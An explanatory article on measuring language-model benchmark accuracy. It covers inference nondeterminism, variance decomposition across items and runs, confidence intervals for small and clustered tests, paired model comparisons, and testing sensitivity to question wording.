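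The software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it processes in a batch. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, instead attribute the changes in order to the way a graphics chip schedules its parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, because a typical server computes exactly the same scores when it receives exactly the same batch of requests.

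To show the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the faster of its two versions took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26.

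LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. But the fix works only among chips of the same type, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out, and customers of commercial services usually don't know which chips are in use.

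Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect test scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. They also ran the models at temperature 0.7 on six combinations, averaging 16 or 64 runs per problem. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across combinations, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. All figures are for BF16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

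| Model | One run at T = 0 | 16 runs at T = 0.7 | 64 runs at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.51 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

For all four models, the average of many random runs was easier to reproduce than a single greedy run, even though testers had chosen the greedy run for its repeatability. The first two models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a small rounding difference has more chances to change the outcome. For the first model, 9 points is nearly three problems out of 30. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's greedy accuracy varied by only about 1 point, because changes on individual problems largely cancel out in a longer test.

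These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs at a temperature above 0 and reporting error bars. A tester who can do only one greedy run should use FP32, a more precise number format that nearly eliminated the variation but roughly doubles memory use and running time.

The differences between answers at temperature 0 are a poor sample of the model's possible answers. They arise only where two tokens are almost tied, and how often each token is chosen depends on the server's traffic. The 8 texts in 1,000 that put Feynman's birth in "New York City" therefore don't mean that the model gave those words a probability of 0.8 percent.

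### Keeping the runs independent

The standard error formula assumes that runs on an item are independent, meaning the result of one run doesn't affect the chance of success in another. A temperature above 0 doesn't guarantee this.

Each run needs a fresh context with nothing from earlier runs, including reasoning the user doesn't see. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* explains that the model's earlier reasoning carries forward within a conversation when it is in the history. The tester should also turn off any feature that carries memories between chats.

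The tester also has to make sure that the model generates a new answer in every run. Some testing software saves answers and returns the saved copy when a request is repeated. This saves money, but a hundred runs then produce only one independent answer. Saving the model's processing of the question is harmless as long as the decoder still draws a new answer. Reusing the same random seed, the starting value from which software generates its random numbers, can cause a similar problem because the decoder may make the same choices each time. Long answers that match word for word at a temperature of 0.7 or 1 are a sign of one of these faults.

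Models that work as agents, using tools and editing files, can change things outside the conversation. If a model saves a working program in a shared folder during one run, it may find the program in the next run and succeed without solving the problem. A failed run can also break something that later runs need. The tester should restore the same files, databases and accounts before each run, and give simultaneous runs separate copies.

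All runs should use the same version of the model. OpenAI offers some models under dated names, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", and others under names like "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", which don't identify a fixed version. A dated name is safer for a test that lasts several weeks. If only an undated name is available, a tester comparing two wordings should alternate between them so that an unannounced update affects both about equally.

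Even when all of this works, the runs are independent only for estimating accuracy on a single item. Ten runs on each of 100 items are not 1,000 independent observations of the model's general accuracy, because the ten runs on a hard item tend to fail together. Miller warns against calculating a standard error as though all 1,000 were independent.

Finally, the tester should record everything that could change the success rate: the exact model name, the dates, the full prompt, the temperature and any top-p setting, the level of reasoning effort, the seeds, and the software and number format if the tester runs the model directly. The tester should also record the limit on answer length. At a temperature of 0.7, OLMo-3-7B reached La Rosa's limit of 1,024 tokens in 47 percent of its MMLU-Pro answers, so a higher limit might have raised its measured accuracy.

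## Estimating accuracy and its uncertainty from repeated answers

Ten runs on each of 100 items give a good estimate of a model's accuracy, but they don't count as 1,000 independent observations. The right standard error depends on whether the tester wants to estimate accuracy on those 100 items or on all questions like them.

### Two sources of chance

Suppose the questions in a test are a random sample from a large population of similar questions, such as all the grade-school word problems its writers might have included. The model has a success rate p on each question in that population, and the tester wants to estimate μ, the average of those rates. The tester samples n questions and runs the model K times on each. Chance affects the estimate in two ways, because the sampled questions may be easier or harder than average and the model may do better or worse on them than it usually would.

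On one item, the share of correct runs is p + e, where e is the luck of those K runs. The share therefore misses μ by (p − μ) + e. Squaring this and averaging over all the items and runs that might have come up (written E) gives the variance of the share:

E[(p − μ)²] + 2E[(p − μ)e] + E[e²]

E[(p − μ)²] is the between-item variance, B. The middle term is zero, because the luck of the runs averages out to zero on every item, easy or hard. As for E[e²], a single run has a variance of p(1 − p), so the mean of K independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. The average of this over all items is W/K, where W is the average within-item variance. The test score is the mean of n such shares, and taking the mean of n independent quantities divides the variance by n:

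Var(mean) = (B + W/K) / n

Adding items reduces both parts of the variance, but adding runs reduces only W/K. *Beyond the Singular* derives the same formula and writes W as μ − μ² − B. For items scored 0 or 1, B and W therefore add up to μ(1 − μ), so at a given accuracy, a test with a larger B has a smaller W.

The tester can estimate W by calculating share × (1 − share) × K/(K − 1) for each item and averaging the results. The factor K/(K − 1) corrects for the fact that a few runs scatter less around their own mean than around the true rate. To estimate B, the tester calculates the variance of the items' shares and subtracts W/K, since luck also spreads the shares apart. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared two models on a set of math problems with five runs per item and found that estimates of the between-item variance without this correction were off by about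 70 percent, even with 2,000 items.

Some testers instead run the whole test K times and report the standard deviation of the K total scores. That standard deviation leaves out B, and it estimates the effect of W poorly because it uses only K numbers. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five runs each, the variance estimate from the five totals was about 500 times as variable as the item-by-item estimate.

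### How many runs per item

Miller advises choosing K so that W/K is much smaller than B, since further runs then barely reduce the variance of the mean. In Miller's earlier example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The variance of the mean with K runs per item is then (1 + 2/K)/3 times its value with one run.

| Runs per item | Variance relative to one run | Standard error with 100 items |
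|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 4/9 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 2/5 | 0.032 |
| Unlimited | 1/3 | 0.029 |

The second run removes a third of the variance, four runs remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. A tester could reach the same limit of 0.029 with 300 items and one run each. For a fixed total of N answers, the variance is (K × B + W)/N, which is lowest when K is 1. If new items cost nothing, the tester should therefore add items before runs.

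The limit varies a lot between real tests. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with five runs per problem, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80 percent of the problems. Because few problems had mixed results, W was small. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 percent for the median model, and by 23 percent for the model that varied most.

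*Beyond the Singular* reports a much larger gain. In its experiments, four open-weight models answered each item 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. On MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning questions based on long stories, the standard error for Ministral 8B fell from 1.82 points with a single greedy answer per item to 0.91 points with 50 sampled answers. The variance therefore fell by three quarters, which is more than is possible in Miller's example, because this model's success rates were more often near 50%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated sampling would probably also help more on the LeetCode problems at a higher temperature.

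A tester usually doesn't know B and W in advance, and one run per item can't separate them, because every item then scores either 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item to estimate both roughly and decide whether to do more runs. On their benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer. One run per item still gives a valid standard error of μ if the test has enough items.

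### Reading a probability instead of sampling

If the model answers with a single token, the tester may not need repeated runs. Some services and most software for open-weight models report the probability of each likely next token. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice item is B, and the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.65, 0.20 and 0.05. The tester can record a score of 0.65 instead of drawing a letter and recording 0 or 1. This removes W from the formula, so one pass through the test is as precise as an unlimited number of runs. In Miller's example, it cuts the variance by two thirds.

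This doesn't work if the model reasons before answering. By the time it reaches the final letter, its reasoning has usually determined the answer, as in the earlier example of the American actress, and the probability of that letter may be close to 0 or 1. To find the overall success rate, the tester would have to average over many lines of reasoning, which again requires many runs.

### Twenty answers to four items

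A small invented test shows why the tester has to decide what the score is meant to describe. In it, a model answers each of four items five times.

| Item | Correct runs | Share correct | Estimated variance of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 0 |

Ten of the 20 answers are correct, so the mean is 0.5. Treating the answers as 20 independent draws gives a standard error of √(0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.11. This standard error is wrong whatever the tester wants to know.

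If the tester cares only about these four items, their difficulty is fixed and the only uncertainty comes from chance variation between runs. The average of the last column is 0.1, so the standard error is √(0.1 / 20) ≈ 0.07. The earlier 0.11 is too large here because it counts the lasting difference between easy and hard items as chance. If the tester repeated all 20 runs, the model would probably do well on item 1 and badly on item 4 again.

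If the four items stand for a larger population, the tester has only four independent observations, the four shares. They differ from the mean by 0.5, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.5, so their variance is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.227. Dividing by 3 instead of 4 corrects for measuring the shares from their own mean. The standard error is √(0.227 / 4) ≈ 0.24. A standard error of 0.11 is much too small here because calculating it that way treats five answers to one item as if they were answers to five different items.

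The standard error of 0.24 already includes random variation between runs. Subtracting W/K = 0.1/5 = 0.02 from the variance of the item means leaves an estimate of 0.207 for B. With unlimited runs on the same four items, the standard error would still be √(0.207 / 4) ≈ 0.23.

Four items are also too few for the usual confidence interval. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.5 gives a range from 0.03 to 0.97, which is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from only four numbers. The standard correction for small samples replaces 1.96 with 3.18, which widens the interval to between −0.26 and 1.26, a range that includes every possible accuracy. The 0.07 is unreliable too. Item 1 contributes no variance to it because all five answers were correct, but a model with a true success rate of 0.6 on that item would get five out of five about 8 percent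 of the time.

The same errors show up in larger tests. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6 percent of Zhou and colleagues' problems. A 95 percent interval computed as if the 495 runs were independent is 8.6 points wide. The correct interval is 4.1 points wide for accuracy on those 99 problems and 18.2 points wide for accuracy on the population of similar problems. In simulations based on three of the models, intervals computed as if all runs were independent contained the population accuracy only 60 to 72 percent of the time.

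### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) names the two quantities that the tester might be estimating. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular items in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to them. In the four-item test, both estimates are 0.5, but the standard error is 0.07 for benchmark accuracy and 0.24 for generalized accuracy.

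Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the items matter in themselves. Wang's examples are a driving theory test whose questions are all public and a set of important unsolved problems. Most people who quote a test score want to make a broader claim, such as that a model is good at chemistry, so they need generalized accuracy. They also have to assume that the items resemble a random sample of chemistry questions, which is often doubtful. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the most recent public LeetCode problems, which are not a random sample of programming problems. The standard error doesn't account for this kind of mismatch.

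Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings. The report also explains that the common practice of dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √n gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple version for one kind of test looks like this:

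log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is a model's success rate on an item. It is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty and about 0.88 when ability is 2 units higher. The method treats item difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates that distribution's spread along with each model's ability. Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to the results of 22 models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The estimated accuracies were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The extra precision depends on the additional assumptions being roughly right, although the method provides some ways to check them.

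Mixed models can also separate B from W. A group of the tested language models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. On Penguins in a Table, the models were more consistent from run to run on each question, but their success rates differed more between questions. On Formal Fallacies, more of the variation came from repeated answers to the same question. The average does not show this difference. Extra runs would improve the estimate more for Formal Fallacies, while Penguins in a Table needs more questions.

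Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models. The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

### Using repeated answers to find faulty items

If a good model's answers to an item are almost always marked wrong, the item may be very hard or its answer key may be wrong. *Beyond the Singular* uses repeated runs to help distinguish these cases. The model's wrong answers are likely to vary if the item is hard, but if the key is wrong, the model may keep giving the same correct answer.

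To test this idea, the researchers used 50 answers from Llama 3.1 70B to each problem in GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems. They grouped the answers to each problem by meaning, then calculated a consistency score by multiplying each group's share by the natural logarithm of that share and adding up the results. The score is 0 if all the answers agree and −0.69 if they split evenly between two groups. The researchers selected the problems with a success rate of at most 10 percent and a consistency score of at least −0.8.

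There were 18 such items, and a manual check found that eight (44 percent) had wrong answers in the key or ambiguous wording. In one, two neighbors each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat together in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the key listed 150 because its writer had added 4 and 1 instead of 4 and 4.

Checking 18 items by hand is much quicker than checking 1,319. But according to the same paper, about 5 percent of GSM8K items have errors, which would be around 66 items, so the search probably missed most of them. It will miss a faulty item whenever the model makes the same mistake as the answer key. It will also flag sound items that the model consistently misunderstands, so a person still has to check each flagged item.

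In the same data, the best and worst of Llama 3.1 8B's single runs on GSM8K were 18.6 points apart. With 50 independent runs, the formula for a fixed set of items predicts a gap of about 3 points, close to what the paper reports for Qwen2.5 7B (2.3 points) and Ministral 8B (3.1 points). The 18.6-point gap is far too large to be luck, so something, such as a software fault, probably affected one or more whole runs. A tester who sees a gap like this should look for the cause before averaging the runs.

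### Intervals for small tests

Many tests of advanced abilities have fewer than 100 items because good ones are expensive to write. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that testers should not use the normal interval (the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, 95 percent normal intervals contained it 92.5 percent of the time, and the rate was lower for smaller tests.

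They recommend two replacements for the normal interval when the observations are independent. One is the Wilson interval, which contains every success rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, meaning that the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of that rate. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate rate. The normal interval calculates it from the observed share, so it has zero width when every answer is correct.

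The Bayesian interval is based on the initial assumption that all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. After S successes and F failures, the success rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95 percent of it. Here are all three intervals for ten runs of one item.

| Correct runs | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
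| 10 of 10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

After ten correct runs out of ten, the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 72 percent.

Neither replacement is right for a test score based on several runs per item, because runs on the same item are not independent observations of μ. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for groups of related questions can be applied here by treating each item as a group. The method gives each group its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall accuracy, and estimates how widely these rates vary. In their simulations with grouped questions, it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size.

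These simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian methods, because the simulated accuracies came from the same distribution that the methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal intervals.

The bootstrap, another popular method, draws new sets of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and measures how much the score varies. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using it with fewer than 100 items. But with 99 items, Zhou and colleagues' bootstrap intervals contained the true value in 93.5 to 95.6 percent of simulations, so the bootstrap seems to become adequate at around that size.

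Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo reports that Bowyer and colleagues' method for comparing two models on the same items gets worse above about 125 items. A more basic problem is that only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

### Items that share a source

Everything so far assumes that the tester drew the items independently. But many tests have several questions about the same passage, or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage give less information than ten unrelated ones.

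Clustered standard errors allow for this. The tester subtracts the mean from every score, then multiplies the results together for each pair of different questions in the same group. The variance of the mean becomes

usual variance + (sum of these products) / n²

with each pair counted in both orders. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out. If they always match, each group counts as one observation. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

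| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (math in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

On DROP, ignoring the groups makes the standard error about a third of what it should be. With groups of equal size m and correlation ρ between scores in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. MGSM has ten versions of each problem, and accounting for these groups nearly doubles its standard error, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28.

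Repeated runs on the same item also form a group. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.74. With five runs, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.74 ≈ 4, so an interval that treats the runs as independent should be about half as wide as it needs to be for generalized accuracy, which matches the observed width.

Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of a math problem from one template by changing the names and numbers. The model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95 percent intervals stayed the same width, so with ten templates they contained the right value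 only 51 percent of the time. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap version of clustering, raised this to only 85 percent.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 projects, because tasks from the same project differ more from each other than versions of one math problem do. Drawing 40 tasks from only two projects raised the standard deviation of the accuracy estimate from 7.1 to 9.0 points. But with two projects, resampling by project gave intervals that contained the true accuracy only 53 percent of the time, and the method could not be used with a single project.

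Qiu estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier models' published results, and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for average accuracy back to between 93 and 98 percent, but it worked less well for pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

### Comparing two models

Testers often want to know which of two models is better. If both models answer the same items, comparing them item by item is much more precise than comparing their total scores.

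| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 55 | 15 |
| New model wrong | 5 | 25 |

The new model scores 70 percent and the old one 60 percent. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.21/100 + 0.24/100) ≈ 0.067, and the gap of 0.10 would be only 1.5 standard errors. In a paired comparison, the tester subtracts the old model's score from the new model's on each item. The difference is 1 on 15 items, −1 on 5 and 0 on the other 80. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, so the standard error is √(0.19/100) ≈ 0.044. The gap is then 2.3 standard errors, which is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

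Pairing helps because the same items tend to be hard for different models, so much of the between-item variance cancels out. Run-to-run randomness remains, because each model's random draws are separate. Repeated runs can therefore be much more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one. Wang examined question-level results for very many model pairs and found that, after pairing, run-to-run randomness usually contributed more variance than the choice of items. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models score about 50 percent.

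| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comparison, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate comparison, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

This pattern depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, random variation between runs contributed more to the uncertainty at a temperature of 0.8, and the choice of items contributed more at 0.2. The total was similar at both. Even pairing and five runs per problem may not be enough to tell models apart. When Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models by score in their tests at 0.3, they could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs.

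When each model has been run only once per item and only the overall scores are available, Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models scoring near 50 percent on 500 items, that is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so a difference of less than 4 points could easily be due to chance.

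Before running a test, the tester can estimate how many items it needs. Let D be the between-item variance of the difference between the two models' success rates, and let W₁ and W₂ be their within-item variances. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5 percent level, the tester needs about

n = 7.85 × (D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / δ²

Miller gives an example where D is 1/9 and both within-item variances are 1/6. With 198 items, increasing the runs per item from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take 969 items even if answers to the same item did not vary between runs.

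*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models, each with two sets of supporting software. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be luck. According to a power analysis from that paper, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per task, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

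The formula gives almost the same numbers if D is left out and the score's standard deviation from run to run is 1.5 points. These numbers therefore seem to apply to differences in benchmark accuracy on those 500 tasks. To show that the improvement carries over to other software tasks, a tester would have to include D and might need more tasks as well as more runs.

With enough runs on a fixed set of questions, even a tiny difference in accuracy between two models becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true/false questions, where one model answers each question correctly 60 percent of the time and another 61 percent. Enough runs would prove that the second model is better. But if each model answered every question many times and gave its most common answer, both would get all 100 right.

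## Testing the same question in different words

The standard errors so far account for chance variation between runs and in the choice of questions, but not in how each question is worded. Running the same text more times can't show whether a model would do as well with different wording.

To test whether a model is sensitive to wording, the tester has to reword the question, which is harder than repeating it because the new wording can change what the question asks or how difficult it is. If it does, a different score is no evidence of that sensitivity.

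### Drawing a question and then a phrasing

In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson describe a test item as the result of two draws. The test's writers pick a question from all those they might have asked, then pick a phrasing from all the natural ways of asking it. This adds a term to the formula from classical test theory. For question i in wording j,

score_ij = θ_i + s_ij + e_ij

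where θ_i is the model's underlying accuracy on the question, s_ij is the effect of the wording, and e_ij is the luck of the run. If θ_i is 0.7 and one wording has an effect of −0.2, the model succeeds in half of its runs on that wording. Averaging over many runs removes the luck, but the result is still 0.5.

Jo and Wilson assume that the wording effects average to zero over the natural phrasings of a question. Without this assumption, the scores don't determine the two terms separately, because an accuracy of 0.7 with effects that average zero gives the same scores as an accuracy of 0.8 with effects that average −0.1. The assumption can also serve as a definition of θ_i as the average over natural phrasings, much as a true score is an average over repetitions.

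Benchmarks normally have only one phrasing of each question, and the same few people or the same software write them all, so the phrasings share a style. Suppose wording effects have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 100 independently phrased questions, the average effect will typically be about 0.15/√100 = 0.015, which is small. But if all 100 questions share a style that makes the model score 5 percentage points lower, the benchmark understates its accuracy by about that much, and adding questions in the same style won't reduce the error.

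Writing several paraphrases of each question reduces this problem, but software that writes paraphrases has a style too. Jo and Wilson show that as more paraphrases are added, the average approaches θ_i plus the average effect of the generator's style. They argue that this leftover error will be smaller if the generator's wordings are closer to natural ones than the benchmark's. That is likely but not certain, because a generator could be close to natural usage overall and still overuse a few phrasings that help the model. Since nobody can list all the ways people would ask a question, they treat rewording as a check on whether a conclusion still holds when the wording changes, not as a way to find the true accuracy.

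### What counts as a paraphrase

Researchers use "prompt sensitivity" for the effect of almost any change to a prompt (the text a user gives a model), including changes that are not paraphrases. The table shows several changes to one item: "A shirt costs $40 after a 20 percent discount. What did it cost before the discount?"

| Change | Example | What a different score may show |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "After the store took 20 percent off, a shirt costs $40. What was its original price?" | Sensitivity to the wording of the question |
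| New instruction template | "Reply with a number only" becomes "Explain, then give the answer" | Sensitivity to the instructions, or a scoring problem |
| Reordered options | $50 moves from option B to option D | A preference for certain letters or positions |
| Altered numbers | The shirt costs $60 after a 25 percent discount | Difficulty with the new numbers, or memory of the old ones |
| Typing errors | "A shrit csots $40" | Sensitivity to noisy text |

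Changing the numbers creates a new item with a new answer. The other changes keep the same answer, but only the paraphrase is the same question put in different words.

Template changes and paraphrases also affect a test score differently. A template surrounds every question, so one that the model handles poorly can lower the score on the whole test. A paraphrase affects one question, and if some paraphrases help and others hurt, their effects largely cancel out in the average. The score can therefore stay stable after rewording even when many individual answers change.

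### Making and checking paraphrases

Large tests have thousands of questions, so most researchers have a language model write the paraphrases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to write five versions of each question, preserving the meaning and avoiding negations. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) used paraphrases from a different model family than the one being tested, so that no model answered questions written in its own style.

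Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, requested paraphrases at five levels, from light to heavy, then measured how much each one differed from the original. The measure is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. If two 100-character questions have 60 matching characters, the change is 1 − 120/200 = 0.4. A paraphrase requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counted as level 2.

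The tester then has to check each paraphrase. Golsefid required each paraphrase to keep every number and had one language model check that it entails the original, meaning that if the paraphrase is true, the original must be too. A paraphrase with an added hint would pass that check, because it still entails the original. In a second check, a language model acting as judge confirmed that the content and the answer had stayed the same.

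Weaker checks let more errors through. Navarro Carranza's software required each paraphrase to differ from the original and be at least 60 percent as long, but it did not compare their meanings. A later manual inspection found that some paraphrases had added or dropped information. Even a small error can affect scoring. One question in Jo and Wilson's paper asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare", but the sample paraphrase offers "bear" and "wear", which both rhyme with it. This may only be a misprint in the paper, but with that text, the scoring rule would mark a correct answer wrong.

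Difficulty is the hardest thing to check. Suppose a small model answers the shirt question 50 times in each of three wordings.

| Wording | Correct runs |
|---|---|
| "A shirt costs $40 after a 20 percent discount. What did it cost before the discount?" | 30 of 50 |
| "After the store took 20 percent off, a shirt costs $40. What was its original price?" | 31 of 50 |
| "A shirt now costs $40, which is 80 percent of its original price. What was the original price?" | 46 of 50 |

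All three describe the same sale and have the same answer, $50, so a person or a language model checking the meaning would probably approve them. But an easy mistake is to add 20 percent to $40 and answer $48. The wording with "80 percent" makes that mistake less likely because the 20 percent discount has already been subtracted from 100 percent.

The gap between 0.62 and 0.92 is 3.8 standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. A tester who trusts the check on meaning will conclude that the model is very sensitive to wording, but a class of students might show the same gap. To find out, the tester could give each wording to a different group of people and compare their success rates. If the "80 percent" wording is easier for people too, the tester could remove it, which would lower the model's average from 0.71 to 0.61. The tester should not remove a wording merely because the tested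 model does unusually well or badly on it, since that would hide the effect the test is meant to measure.

The tester then runs the model several times on each approved wording, with the same settings. With only one run per wording, a failure could come from the wording or from chance. To calculate the score, the tester averages the runs for each wording, then the wordings for each item, then the items. An item's wordings form a group, just as its runs do, so Jo and Wilson calculate the confidence interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole items, each with all its wordings.

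### From small effects to a spread of 76 points

One of the earlier tests with paraphrases found almost no effect. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They chose 437 of them because GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did not consistently answer them correctly. GPT-3 might therefore have been failing because of odd phrasing rather than because it had learned the misconceptions.

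To test whether odd phrasing had caused many of the failures, Lin and colleagues used software to paraphrase the questions, then filtered and edited the results by hand. GPT-3 gave the same false answer, three seconds, to "How long is a goldfish's memory?" and "How long does a goldfish remember something?" The models' scores on the paraphrases were close to those on the original questions. If odd phrasing had caused many of the failures, scores should have risen, because the paraphrases had not gone through the same selection as the originals.

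They also did the opposite, keeping the form of each question but changing one to three words so that it no longer invited a misconception. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but it correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. The largest models did well on these control questions, which is further evidence that the form of the questions was not the main problem.

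Later work on formatting found much larger differences. Golsefid cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which format changes that kept the meaning, such as different capital letters, spaces and separators, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on a single task. Because this figure is a maximum, it doesn't show how large the effect typically is, and it doesn't cover paraphrases.

Also in 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues published a collection of reworded instructions, with about 150 versions for each task. People and a language model wrote the versions, and people checked them all. Jo and Wilson used part of this collection to test seven open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on eight tasks. For each question, they picked 20 wordings at random and reordered any answer options.

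The score on the original wording differed from the average over the new ones by up to 15 percentage points. Whether it was higher or lower depended on the model and the task. On a rhyming task, for example, the new wordings raised the accuracy of a Llama model but lowered that of a Qwen and a Gemma model. On a task about judging causes, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one with the original wordings but lower with the new ones.

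Jo and Wilson also report that the score on one wording was typically 10 to 50 points away from the question's average. This figure can't show how much of the variation comes from the wording, because they appear to have run each wording only once, at a temperature of 0.9. A single run scores either 0% or 100%, so a model with a 50% success rate on every wording would always be 50 points from its average.

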